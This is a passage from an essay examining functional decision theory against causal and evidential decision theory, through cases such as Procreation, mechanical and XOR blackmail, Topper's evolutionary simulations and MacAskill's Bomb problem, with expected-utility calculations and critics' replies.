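end on the same function as your answer on heads, which can be true even if nobody on tails thinks anything.

### Choosing whether to have been created

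Treating your own existence as an open question can also protect you from a mistake. Suppose a predictor wakes you after a very long sleep. She gives you a button only if either humanity has flourished and she predicted you would press it, or humanity has died out and she predicted you wouldn't. Pressing it costs you $100 and does nothing else. (Fallenstein's version has a far worse penalty.) Each fate was 50% likely, she is right 99% of the time, and she has given you the button.

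If an evidential reasoner supposes that she presses the button, and takes into account that she has been given it, she concludes that there is a 99% probability that humanity has flourished. If she supposes that she doesn't press it, the probability falls to 1%. She therefore presses it, as though paying $100 could save humanity. An FDT agent sees that humanity's fate doesn't depend on her decision function, so she keeps her money.

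A CDT agent also keeps her money, even though she takes into account that she has been given the button. So the mistake comes from combining that evidence with evidential reasoning, and it doesn't show that learning from your own existence is always wrong. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends some rules for such learning as independently justified rules about what to believe. If so, their bad results when combined with EDT are no reason to think the beliefs they produce are false.

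One attempted compromise is to keep every possibility in the sum but count those in which you never exist as worth zero. The evidential reasoner still presses the button. Adding the same amount to the value of every outcome normally makes no difference to a decision, but here it can, because the possibilities without you stay at zero. An agent who leaves her existence open therefore has to decide how good or bad it would be never to have existed, compared with the lives she might lead.

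That comparison is central to *You're in Newcomb's Box*, a LessWrong post from 2011. In its thought experiment, you may take one or both of two boxes, each containing $100. You then learn that a god called Prometheus, whose predictions are usually right, created you from a blueprint and made only people he expected to take one box. An FDT agent who is glad to exist takes one box and gives up the other $100. One commenter replies that even if 10,000 people would give up the extra money for every one who would take it, he already knows he is one of those who would take it.

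*Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, by omnizoid, gives a harsher version in which the creator makes only people who he predicts will cut off their own legs. Life without legs is better than no life, so an FDT agent cuts them off. omnizoid objects that you already exist by the time you decide, just as the sleeper who had to cut off a leg was already awake. A commenter suggests that the dispute depends on whether you can be mistaken about your own existence. But as with l-zombies, an FDT agent can agree that she certainly exists. She and omnizoid disagree about whether to hold that fact fixed when she imagines choosing differently.

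*You're in Newcomb's Box* also argues that evolution created all of us on similar terms. You exist because your ancestors had children, so perhaps you should have as many as possible, whatever it takes. The post presents this as an argument for readers to refute, and an FDT agent can refute it because evolution doesn't work out what you will decide. Your genes may give you an urge to have children, but they don't compute your decision, just as the lesion doesn't compute a smoker's. The argument is stronger if your parents decided to have you by reasoning as you do.

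### A father who reasoned the same way

Schwarz's best-known counterexample in *On Functional Decision Theory*, Procreation, is about a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. The man values existing very highly, even if he is miserable. If FDT had recommended staying childless, there is a good chance that he would never have been born. According to Schwarz, FDT therefore tells him to have children.

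To see why FDT seems committed to this, give a happy, childless life a value of 100, a miserable life with children 80, and never existing 0. Let c be the man's probability that his father's decision came from the same function with the same inputs. Suppose that otherwise his father would have had him anyway. Then:

> U(have children) = 80
>
> U(stay childless) = (1 − c) × 100

He should have children if c is above 20%. As in the earlier cases, his father's choice changes with his own because both depend on one function, and he doesn't treat his existence as settled because he doesn't condition on it. A CDT or EDT agent knows that he exists, so he stays childless.

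In real life, c will usually be tiny, because very few fathers have decided whether to have children by anything like FDT, and a father's circumstances are rarely the same as his son's. The case is therefore unimportant for most people's plans, but Schwarz can stipulate a higher value.

Some commenters on Schwarz's post argue that the story is impossible. The son has children because his own existence is at stake. For his father to have had the same reason, the grandfather must also have followed FDT, and so on back through the generations. But some ancestor must have had a father who did not follow FDT. That ancestor's existence didn't depend on FDT's advice, so he would have stayed childless, and the family would have ended with him.

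This shows that the line can't begin with someone who knows the truth about his father. But the first FDT follower in the family could have mistakenly believed that his own father followed FDT too. He would then have had the same inputs as his descendants and would have had children for the same reason. Each man in the line should therefore allow for being the mistaken one, which lowers c but need not bring it below 20%. Schwarz also points out that he claimed only that the son has reason to believe his father faced the same choice, and that CDT and EDT handle this without paradox.

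Another complaint comes from Heighn, who has defended FDT in a long exchange with omnizoid and argues that Procreation is unfair because it punishes people for following FDT rather than for what they decide. omnizoid answers that people could follow CDT instead and avoid the misery of Heighn's agents.

Heighn's charge that the problem is unfair is doubtful as it stands. The father's theory affects the outcome only through the act it recommends, so any other theory that recommended the same act would have had the same result. By Yudkowsky and Soares's own standard, that makes the problem as fair as Newcomb's.

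Schwarz's comparison between the two theories is lopsided, though, because his happy CDT agent has a father who followed FDT and had children even though it made him miserable. This is like pairing a defector with a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma and noting that the defector gets $1,001,000. If each father followed the same theory as his son and faced the same choice, CDT fathers would have no children, so there would be no CDT sons, while FDT sons would exist but be miserable.

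Even this version supports FDT less than the transparent-box problem does. After many rounds with transparent boxes, a survey of everyone who played would show that the one-boxers were richer. In Procreation, FDT comes out ahead only if you count people who were never born, and so can't be surveyed, as having done badly. Schwarz says he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

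FDT also doesn't advise the man to have children if he doesn't mind the thought of never having been born. Many people strongly want to go on living but don't think it would have been bad for them never to have existed. If he gives never existing a value of 80 or more, he should stay childless under FDT whatever c is. Schwarz rules this out by stipulating that the man values even a miserable existence. Anyone who does value even a miserable existence, and who would answer "destroy" to save humanity on a toss that never happened, has little ground for refusing to have children here.

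For everyone else, Procreation is a reason to restrict P, which FDT doesn't specify. An agent could build her own existence into her starting beliefs and change nothing else. She would still cooperate with her twin and pay Nesov's mugger, because she exists whether the coin lands heads or tails. She would keep her legs, take both of Prometheus's boxes and stay childless. But she would need to explain why she may assume her own existence from the start but not the contents of a full box she can see.

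## Threats sent only to people predicted to pay

An FDT agent doesn't take a threat for granted when she chooses, just as she doesn't take a full box for granted. In the mechanical blackmail problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares took from Soares and Fallenstein, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both you and her. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information online unless you pay $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of you $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program after starting it. She wants the money but not the publicity, so she starts the program only if she predicts that you would pay when threatened. The program then sends you a letter. Suppose for now that her predictions are always right. You have received the letter. Should you pay?

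CDT and EDT agents pay because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can follow this reasoning, so she threatens them. Before the threat, either agent would have paid for a way to commit to refusing.

An FDT agent's decision function has one output for "letter" and another for "no letter", and she is now choosing the output for "letter". The blackmailer's prediction depends on that output, and the prediction determines whether a letter comes. If the agent imagines her function returning "pay", she imagines the blackmailer foreseeing this and sending the threat, so she loses $1,000. If she imagines it returning "refuse", she imagines the blackmailer leaving her alone, so she loses nothing. She therefore refuses, even with the letter in her hand. (When the blackmailer never errs, nobody who would refuse ever gets a letter.)

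She also wouldn't want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay. A function with this exception would return "pay" for the input "letter", and the blackmailer would predict that too.

In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the victim is an AI that trades shares. A researcher who has its source code threatens to release a virus that would crash the market, costing the researcher and the AI $150 million each, unless the AI pays $100 million. They also describe a harder version, called retro blackmail. The researcher steals the AI's original code, and the AI then gets a chance to rewrite itself to refuse all such threats. The researcher then decides whether to release the virus, using the stolen code to predict what the AI did with that chance.

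A CDT agent turns down the chance to rewrite itself, because nothing it does now can affect the stolen code. If it expects the threat to come anyway, being unable to pay would cost it $50 million, so it might give up as much as $49 million to avoid the rewrite. A CDT agent that chooses whole policies refuses to pay in the first version but still pays in the retro version. To refuse in both, the agent must also recognise that the researcher's prediction and its own choice depend on the same function.

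### When the blackmailer makes mistakes

Suppose the blackmailer always recognises people who would pay, but has a probability e of wrongly predicting that someone who would refuse will pay. Then:

> U(pay) = −$1,000
>
> U(refuse) = −e × $1,000,000

An FDT agent refuses if e is below 0.1% and pays if it is above. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which e is 0.09%, so refusing costs $900 on average. If their agent gets a letter, she knows the blackmailer has misjudged her, but she still refuses and loses the $1,000,000. They add that she would pay if e were "0.011%", but refusing would then cost only $110 on average. This is probably a misprint for 0.11%, which would make the cost $1,100.

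For an FDT agent to refuse, the blackmailer has to be far more accurate than the driver in the desert, whom she pays even if he is right only slightly more than half the time. Suppose the blackmailer is right 99% of the time about both payers and refusers, as Newcomb's predictor is. On average, paying then costs 0.99 × $1,000, or $990, and refusing costs 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000, so an FDT agent pays. At these stakes, she refuses only if the blackmailer is more than 1,000 times as likely to threaten someone who would pay as someone who would refuse. With the $100 million demand and the $150 million virus, the threshold is 1.5 times.

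This blackmailer gains $1,000 if her victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if her victim refuses, so she should start the program only if she is more than 99.9% sure of being paid. But a blackmailer with nothing to lose might threaten everybody. If more than one blackmailer in a thousand did this, and you couldn't tell which kind you faced, FDT would have you pay whenever you were threatened. Blackmailers who do have something to lose would then predict that you would pay, and would threaten you too.

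In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a case where you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. She is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting who will pay. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. He dismisses the point that people who refuse rarely receive threats, because once you have received one, "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

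A commenter replied that FDT recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent pays the $1 unless e is below one in a million. Schwarz accepted this, but answered that some possible blackmailer is reliable enough that FDT recommends refusing. He is right, and one possible case is enough for his objection. But the commenter's point means that FDT would hardly ever recommend refusing such a small demand from a real blackmailer.

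FDT can also tell you to give in to someone who treats you badly, as in an example that Schwarz and another commenter worked out together. Alice owes Fred $20 for walking her dog. She pays him on Monday, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that she would have paid only $10 if she hadn't predicted that he would return the $9. If Fred follows FDT, he compares ending up with $11 to ending up with $10, and hands over the $9. A CDT agent would keep all $20, but Alice would probably have foreseen this and paid him only $10.

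### A letter about termites

XOR blackmail gets its name from the logician's "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true, and also predicts what you would do if you received a certain letter. She sends it only if exactly one of these is true:

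- You don't have termites, and you will pay her $1,000 when you get the letter.
- You have termites, and you won't pay.

The letter explains all this, and the predictor never makes mistakes. What happens to you depends on your policy and on the termites:

| | You have termites | You don't have termites |
|---|---|---|
| You would pay | no letter; you lose $1,000,000 | letter; you lose $1,000 |
| You would refuse | letter; you lose $1,000,000 | no letter; you lose nothing |

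Let t be your probability of having termites before any letter arrives. Then:

> U(pay) = −t × $1,000,000 − (1 − t) × $1,000
>
> U(refuse) = −t × $1,000,000

A policy of paying costs an extra (1 − t) × $1,000, because your choice controls whether the letter comes but has no effect on the termites. The cost is much larger in Soares and Fallenstein's original version, where a trading AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance that a scandal will cost it $150 million, and the letter asks for $100 million. On average, the AI loses $600,000 if its policy is to refuse and $100.2 million if its policy is to pay.

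An EDT agent pays because, given the letter, paying would mean that she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing would mean that she has termites and loses $1,000,000. The tickle defence, which lets an EDT agent smoke in the lesion problem, doesn't help here, because she pays even if she knows herself perfectly. The predictor can therefore make a steady income by finding EDT agents without termites and writing to them.

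If asked to choose a policy before any letter came, the EDT agent would have chosen to refuse, because her policy is no evidence about whether her house has termites. Her mistake, as with the button that seemed to save humanity, is to combine evidential reasoning with what she has observed.

Lewis accused EDT of "managing the news", meaning that it recommends acts that would be good news even when they do no good. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree but think that his example, Newcomb's problem, doesn't prove it, because other theories, including FDT, also recommend taking one box. XOR blackmail is a better example, since both CDT and FDT recommend refusing to pay.

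CDT and FDT agents refuse for different reasons. A CDT agent who has received the letter reasons that paying would cost her $1,000 whether or not she has termites. She thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and still have termites. That would make the letter false, even though the predictor never errs. An FDT agent with termites thinks that if she had been going to pay, she would not have received the letter. She calculates that a policy of paying costs nothing if she has termites and $1,000 if she doesn't. If t is 50%, an FDT agent therefore values refusing at $500 more than paying, while a CDT agent values it at $1,000 more.

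In *termite dilemma*, a short LessWrong page, Yudkowsky objects to the name "blackmail" because this isn't what people normally mean by the word. The predictor didn't put the termites there, and for someone who refuses to pay, the letter is a free warning about them. If you know that the predictor is checking your house, you learn just as much by being someone who pays, because not getting a letter then means that you have termites. But you pay $1,000 whenever you don't have them.

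### Counting the money

Among people who receive a letter, the payoffs are the same in both problems. Those who pay lose $1,000, and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. FDT still recommends refusing in both if the blackmailer is accurate enough. To defend this, Yudkowsky and Soares have to count the outcomes of people who never received a letter.

Suppose the blackmailer's error rate is 0.09%, and she considers threatening 10,000 people who would pay and 10,000 who would refuse. She threatens all the payers, who lose $10 million in total. She also threatens about nine of the refusers by mistake, and they are ruined, losing $9 million in total. On average, refusers lose $100 less per person than payers.

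Yudkowsky and Soares rest most of their case on averages like these. They argue that FDT agents get more of what they want, and that this gives force to their other arguments, about binding yourself and about the value of information. They write that CDT, EDT and FDT supporters can all agree it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. It would be strange, they argue, if a different theory were correct and you had to hide decision theory textbooks from your family in case they adopted that theory and did worse.

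But a parent could be glad that her daughter is known for refusing threats and still tell her to pay once she has received one. The parent would be judging separately whether the disposition is good and whether the act is rational, as the critics did in the case of the transparent boxes.

Schwarz thinks we should test decision theories on a wide range of problems without asking how the agent got into them. By that test, a selfish CDT agent generally does better. She pays $1,000 when she gets the blackmailer's letter, and takes both boxes when she sees a million dollars. He grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but doesn't consider this an adequate test. He also admits he can't prove his own test is better.

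The Substack post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) argues that each theory does best by its own measure. FDT gets the most utility if you count whatever depends on the agent's decision algorithm, CDT if you count what her act causes, and EDT if you count what her act is evidence for. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly object to dominance, the causal decision theorist's favourite argument, because every theory has its own version of dominance and so dominance can't decide between them. The post in effect applies the same objection to their own argument from utility.

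The parallel isn't exact, because you can count money without first choosing a theory. You could assign people to FDT, CDT or EDT at random, let the predictors study them, and see who ends up richer. The post's objection is that EDT would win such a count in the smoking lesion problem, because EDT agents are less likely to smoke and so will be healthier on average. But they would be healthier only if people with the lesion were less likely to follow EDT. With random assignment, the lesion would be equally common in every group, so the EDT agents would get cancer as often as everyone else and would miss out on smoking.

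So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that FDT agents would be richer on average in the problems they discuss, if we start counting before the predictor acts. This matters a great deal to anyone choosing what kind of agent to build or become. It is weaker evidence about what to do once you have received a threatening letter, because a critic can accept every figure and still say we should start counting when the letter arrives.

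### Pride as a substitute

An agent can deter blackmailers without FDT. Schwarz points out that vengeful CDT agents rarely receive threats either. If an agent would rather be ruined along with her blackmailer than submit, CDT recommends refusing. To refuse the $1,000 demand, she would have to value not giving in at more than $999,000.

However, pride is less flexible than FDT. When the blackmailer was right only 99% of the time, an FDT agent paid and lost $990 on average. A proud agent would refuse and lose $10,000 on average. That might be worth it to her, but she would lose less money by paying. Pride also doesn't help her in Newcomb's problem, though Schwarz replies that such problems hardly ever arise in a world like ours.

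The commenter who defended paying small demands also argues that giving agents new desires blurs the difference between goals and strategies. He compares decision problems to the small tests that programmers run on their code. The theory is a program that takes a problem and returns a strategy, and the problem is a program that takes that strategy and returns a score. A theory passes if no other strategy scores higher, and he claims that only FDT passes every test.

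Schwarz answers that somebody has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails all the tests he discussed. For mechanical blackmail, the programmer must decide whether the test starts before the prediction or after the letter arrives. Refusing scores higher in the first version if the blackmailer is accurate enough, and paying scores higher in the second. Writing the problem as code forces the programmer to choose a version explicitly, but doesn't help them decide which to choose.

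### Which problems are fair

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as CDT and EDT in "fair" problems, where the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard. A problem isn't fair if a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, or to everyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and FDT agents would get nothing in either case.

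Mechanical blackmail is a fair problem only if "behaviour" includes what you would do in situations that never arise, since a perfect predictor never threatens someone who would refuse. A draft that Schwarz quotes made this explicit with the phrase "actual and counterfactual behavior". A critic who thinks only real acts should count will reject this definition of fairness.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they admit that they have no formal definition of fairness. A footnote explains one obstacle. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. The FDT agent always makes the same choice, so she always loses, while a CDT or EDT agent might escape. The punishment depends only on what people do, so the problem seems to fit the informal definition of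 fairness, but it is obviously stacked against her. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her result with that of a CDT agent who must act differently from a copy of a CDT agent. But they don't know how to find such a matching problem in general, or whether one always exists.

Schwarz asks what it means for an outcome to "depend" on behaviour. If it means that behaviour is evidence for the outcome, EDT will often beat FDT in fair problems. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in box B, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he considers it "tailored to FDT".

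The Substack post goes further, and overstates the similarity, by calling Newcomb's problem unfair in exactly the same way as a mind reader who rewards two-boxers. Newcomb's predictor pays you for what you do in the problem you are facing, whereas the mind reader pays you for what you would do in some other problem, so nothing you choose in her presence would help you.

### An evolutionary experiment

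In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), Topper tried to settle the dispute by simulation instead of philosophical argument. Computer agents played a game for 100 rounds in each generation. The program then copied 1% of them, mostly high scorers, removed 1%, mostly low scorers, and changed 0.1% to a random type.

The first game was a prisoner's dilemma with 10,000 agents. A third followed FDT, a third always cooperated, and a third always defected, as CDT agents would. Each player got 7 points if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got 1. Before choosing, each player saw a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. In the first generation, an FDT agent could expect 6.8 points per game, a defector 6.1 and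 a cooperator 3.1. FDT agents came to dominate the population.

When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than the defectors. At around 65%, they began to win. They also took over a population that started with about nine defectors for every FDT agent, but only if random changes of type kept adding new FDT agents. Without those changes, the ratio stayed at about nine to one.

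Topper's second game was the transparent-box problem, with 3,000 agents divided equally between CDT and FDT. Box A held 1,000 points, a full box B held 10,000, and the predictor was right 99% of the time. FDT agents average 9,910 points in this game and CDT agents 1,100, so FDT spread very quickly, even when the whole population started with CDT. Topper then ran the game six times with random prizes and a predictor whose accuracy was anywhere between 50% and 100%, and FDT quickly dominated in three of the runs. FDT has no advantage when the prizes are too close together or the predictor is too inaccurate, because FDT agents then take both boxes as well.

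In the third game, players tried to guess two-thirds of the average of everyone's guesses. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. But Topper had programmed the CDT agents to ignore one another's guesses, and concedes this made their behaviour "perhaps rather shallow". A better-designed CDT agent might have done as well as the FDT agents, so this result is only weak evidence against CDT.

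The first two games show how accurate a signal must be for FDT's kind of cooperation to be worthwhile, and that a few FDT agents can spread among many defectors. They don't resolve Schwarz's objection. In the transparent-box game, an agent's score includes every round in which she found box B empty, so the simulation starts counting before the prediction is made. Schwarz had already granted that FDT agents often do better when scored this way.

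The same choice of starting point would determine whether refusers or payers spread in a blackmail simulation, which Topper didn't run. With an error rate of 0.09%, refusers would lose $900 per round on average and payers $1,000, so refusers would slowly spread. If every round started with a letter already delivered, payers would take over almost at once.

Evolution also selects agents for what they do, regardless of their reasons. The FDT agents in the prisoner's dilemma calculated that they should cooperate when the signal indicated another FDT agent. If they had followed the same rule out of blind loyalty, they would have earned the same points.

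## A bomb placed by a predictor who almost never errs

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case in which nobody but you has anything to gain or lose. You face two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left holds a live bomb, and if you take that box you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you to find out which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and left it empty if the simulation took Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note explaining that she predicted you would take Right, so she put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

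CDT and EDT agents pay the $100, while an FDT agent takes the bomb. MacAskill finds this much harder to believe than anything CDT or EDT recommends. The usual justifications don't apply in his story, because there is no future blackmailer to deter and no driver to repay.

### The price of a death

When you see a bomb in Left, you can take Left anyway or pay to take Right. FDT compares these two policies. Under both, you take Left if it is empty, since that costs nothing. Let e be the predictor's error rate, and let D be how bad it is to burn to death, in dollars.

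If your policy is to take the bomb, the predictor almost always foresees this and leaves Left empty, so you lose nothing. With probability e she predicts wrongly and puts the bomb in Left, and you die. If your policy is to pay, she almost always foresees that and puts the bomb in Left, and you pay $100. With probability e she leaves Left empty, and you take it for free.

> U(take the bomb) = −e × D
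>
> U(pay) = −(1 − e) × $100

When e is 10^-24, taking the bomb is better unless D is more than about $10^26, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. If you held that no amount of money is worth any risk of death, however small, then under FDT you should pay, but you would also have to turn down $100 if you had to cross a road to collect it.

The predictor doesn't need to be nearly this good. If dying is as bad as losing $10 million, an FDT agent takes the bomb whenever the error rate e is below one in 100,000. If e is one in a million, taking the bomb costs $10 on average, while paying costs $100. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, taking the bomb costs $100,000 on average, so an FDT agent pays the $100.

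FDT's recommendation depends on how often the predictor misjudges people who would take the bomb. Almost everyone who sees a live bomb will pay, so she could build a superb record by predicting "Right" for everybody. She would then plant a bomb for every bomb-taker too, and FDT would recommend paying. The calculation assumes that her error rate is the same for bomb-takers as for people who would pay.

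A real person could hardly be sure of that. Let h be your prior probability that someone with this story would plant the bomb whatever you were going to do. Taking the bomb then costs at least h × D, so if D is $10 million, you should pay unless h is below one in 100,000. Elias Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, adds that anyone in this situation should seriously wonder whether she had gone crazy. So FDT would almost certainly recommend that a real person pay. But MacAskill stipulates that the predictor is reliable, and FDT still has to give an answer in that case.

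### What the simulation saw

The calculation also assumes that the simulation saw a bomb. Wei Dai points out in a comment on MacAskill's essay that the story doesn't specify this. A simulation that saw an empty Left box would have taken it, because it was free. The predictor would then leave Left empty for you regardless of how you would respond to a bomb. Your response would matter only if she had made a mistake, so under FDT you should pay.

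If the simulation saw a bomb, it presumably read the note too. The predictor must then have written the note before she knew what the simulation would do. If she left the same note for everyone, you could learn nothing from it about what was in the box. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) describes a predictor who avoids this problem. She shows the simulation a bomb and a note, then leaves both for you if it takes Right and neither if it takes Left, so any note a real person finds is true.

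Schmied simplifies the story by leaving out the note and the simulation. You can see the bomb through the side of the box, and the predictor has somehow predicted what you would do on seeing it. This version removes most of the reason to wonder whether you are the simulation, a doubt that can lead even a CDT agent to take Left. eva thinks that agents who reason about being ghosts do take the bomb, but is unsure how they reach that choice.

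### When the copy has given a different answer

If an FDT agent takes the bomb, the predictor's model must have returned "Right" when her own function returned "Left", so the model failed to copy her in this case. In a prisoner's dilemma, she would defect against a player she knew was not a copy, so it may seem strange that she still gives weight to the model here.

The difference is in how she finds out. If her starting beliefs, P, already included the fact that the other player reasons differently, no possibility in her calculation would contain a copy. In Bomb, P assigns a probability of only 10^-24 to the model failing. She learns that it has failed only by seeing the bomb and then taking it, and FDT doesn't condition on what she sees. In all the other possibilities, her response to a bomb determines whether there is one, and those possibilities determine which choice FDT recommends.

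As with the full box, she can be certain that the bomb is real. Seeing it should also change what she expects of herself, even if she had been 99.9999% sure that she would take a bomb if she saw one. The one-in-a-million chance that she would pay is still a million trillion times greater than the chance that the predictor has misjudged a bomb-taker, so she should now be convinced that she is about to pay. If she takes the bomb anyway, she learns that her original expectation was right and the predictor was wrong.

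### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill generalizes from the case to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you are certain what state the world is in and what each act would get you, you should choose the act that gets you the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this, because without uncertainty you don't need to calculate expected utility. An FDT agent who sees the bomb violates the principle by taking Left, even though she knows that Left means death and Right means losing $100.

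One might object that nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill replies that you are certain of whatever counts as your evidence, and that a similar principle could cover cases where you are nearly certain. The second reply is enough to answer the objection, because you would be foolish to take the bomb to save $100 even if there were a one-in-a-billion chance that it was a dud.

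Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted that FDT has results like this. MacAskill quotes them writing that their agent will follow her calculation even if it means "achieving low utility in the world corresponding to her actual observations". An FDT agent also violates the principle when she leaves the $1,000 beside a full box, and when she pays the driver who has already taken her to the city. Commenters on MacAskill's essay ask how anyone who followed the principle could make a credible promise.

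Like Parfit, he separates good dispositions, such as keeping promises, from rational acts. His answer, which he calls global CDT, judges both by their expected effects. If you could have chosen your character before the predictor examined you, you should have chosen one that takes the bomb. Now that the bomb is there, you should pay. This is consistent, but it means someone with the best character should act against it at the one moment it matters. If she is likely to follow that advice, the predictor will plant the bomb.

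### Losing a bet you could walk away from

Abram Demski, who defends FDT in the comments on MacAskill's essay, thinks MacAskill starts the problem too late. The description of Bomb includes the predictor's error rate, so it also covers the cases in which she predicts you correctly. Demski holds that a decision problem should come with some account of how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge a choice by how well it does over that whole process. If the description included only the bomb in Left and the $100 cost of Right, FDT would recommend paying the $100.

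MacAskill objects that judging choices by your prior expectations would mean ignoring what you learn. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. He argues that you should still choose avocado if you judge by your prior. Demski correctly replies that the policy with the highest expected value on your prior is to eat whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer. An agent can judge policies by her prior and still act on her evidence, as in Dai's example of the urn.

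People who would take the bomb almost never see one. If all eight billion people on Earth had that policy and faced the predictor once a second, her first mistake would take about four million years on average. Over a trillion trillion rounds, one of them would die on average. People who would pay find a bomb in practically every round, and over the same number of rounds they would lose about $10^26 in total. They can't save money by resolving to pay only when the predictor has made a mistake, because the bomb looks the same either way.

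Demski compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who accepts a bet at trillion-trillion-to-one odds in his favour, loses, and then decides the bet was irrational. Another commenter, Vaniver, who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* at MIRI, says the complaint is like calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

But the passengers didn't know that their plane would crash, and the gambler can't take back his bet, whereas the person looking at the bomb knows what will happen and can still avoid it for $100. For this reason, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* answers that the rarity of the case "doesn't matter". A theory of rational action has to give the right advice to whoever is in the situation, even if most people with the same policy are safe.

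Vaniver also gives an example in which a predictor bets two of her dollars against one of yours on a fair coin. You can refuse to pay if you lose, but she pays when you win only if she predicts that you would have paid if you had lost. If you follow Guaranteed Payoffs, you keep your dollar when you lose. The predictor foresees this, so you never collect anything. If you instead pay when you lose, you make 50 cents per bet on average.

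The bet is a better comparison than the plane, because the loser knows how the coin landed and still has a choice. But she may feel that she owes the dollar because she accepted the bet, while the person facing the bomb hasn't agreed to anything. Without that agreement, the bet is a small version of Nesov's counterfactual mugging, and people who would refuse to pay the mugger have no reason to change their minds here.

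Some of Bomb's force also comes from the horror of burning to death. Another commenter on MacAskill's essay imagines a button that pays $100 but has a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning you to death. He thinks most people wouldn't press it, though their reluctance has nothing to do with FDT. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, taking Left costs $10 on average and taking Right costs $99. An FDT agent who sees the fine in Left still takes Left, accepting a $1,000 fine to avoid paying $100. That is odd, but no more so than leaving $1,000 beside a full box. The choice violates Guaranteed Payoffs just as taking Left in Bomb does, so changing the stakes makes FDT's answer easier to accept but doesn't answer MacAskill's argument.

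### A leg for thirty years

The sleeper who must cut off a leg thirty years after waking presents a different difficulty. That predictor is right 99.9% of the time, and she wakes you only if she predicts that you will do it. Let W be the value of waking up and L the cost of cutting off your leg:

> U(cut) = 0.999 × (W − L)
>
> U(keep the leg) = 0.001 × W

FDT tells you to cut off the leg unless doing so is at least about 99.9% as bad as waking up is good.

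A defender of FDT can say that each person who has to cut off her leg has had thirty years of life that she would almost certainly have missed with a different policy. The defender can't say that this hardly ever happens to people who follow FDT, because if 1,000 people would cut off a leg, the predictor wakes about 999 of them, and every one of them then has to do it. The person who takes the bomb gets nothing in return for her death, though other people with her policy each saved $100.

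FDT's advice therefore needs a different defence in each case. In Bomb, it almost never hurts the people who follow it. In the leg case it hurts nearly all of them, but they have already had something worth more. The Substack post objects to the advice in both cases on the grounds that nothing you do now can change what has already happened. This objection applies even when the predictor was right, as she was in the leg case.

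### Which premise to give up

Soares's method of dividing a problem by whether the prediction was accurate gives the same answer as FDT's calculation. If the predictor was accurate, an agent who takes Left finds it empty and saves $100. If the predictor was wrong, the agent dies. The probability of a wrong prediction is 10^-24, so the agent should take Left.

This may persuade someone who hasn't yet looked in the box. But once she has seen the bomb, taking Left would mean that the prediction was wrong, just as taking two full boxes did. She can keep using the figure of 10^-24 only if she doesn't update her probabilities on seeing the bomb, and a critic thinks that is the mistake.

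By the same method, a critic who rejects FDT's advice here must also reject it for a perfect predictor. That is easy to accept, because if the predictor never erred, everyone who saw a bomb would take Right, as the critic advises. They would each lose $100 and nobody would burn.

A defender of FDT therefore has to give up Guaranteed Payoffs, including the version for near-certainty. She must hold that it can be rational to take an option you know is worse. A critic has to give up the idea that it remains rational to carry out a policy that was the best one at the start. He must accept that people who are rational by his standards will pay $100 in almost every round, when a different policy would nearly always have cost them nothing. Someone who thinks death is worse than losing $10^26 can keep both ideas in this case, but not in the version with the fine.

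Here too, a CDT agent would pay to bind herself before the prediction, in this case almost $100. Schwarz, writing about Newcomb's problem, adds that binding turns your future self into something like an automaton, which carries out your plan without deciding. Someone who never bound herself still has to decide, with the bomb in front of her.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* sums up the disagreement as "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and doubts that the word "rational" can show which side is correct. It compares Bomb to a ransomware attack in which an extortionist locks a company's files only if she predicts that it will pay. The calculation is the same as for mechanical blackmail, with $100 as the demand and D as the ruin. But the comparison reintroduces an opponent, which makes refusing look more sensible, and FDT's argument doesn't rely on one.

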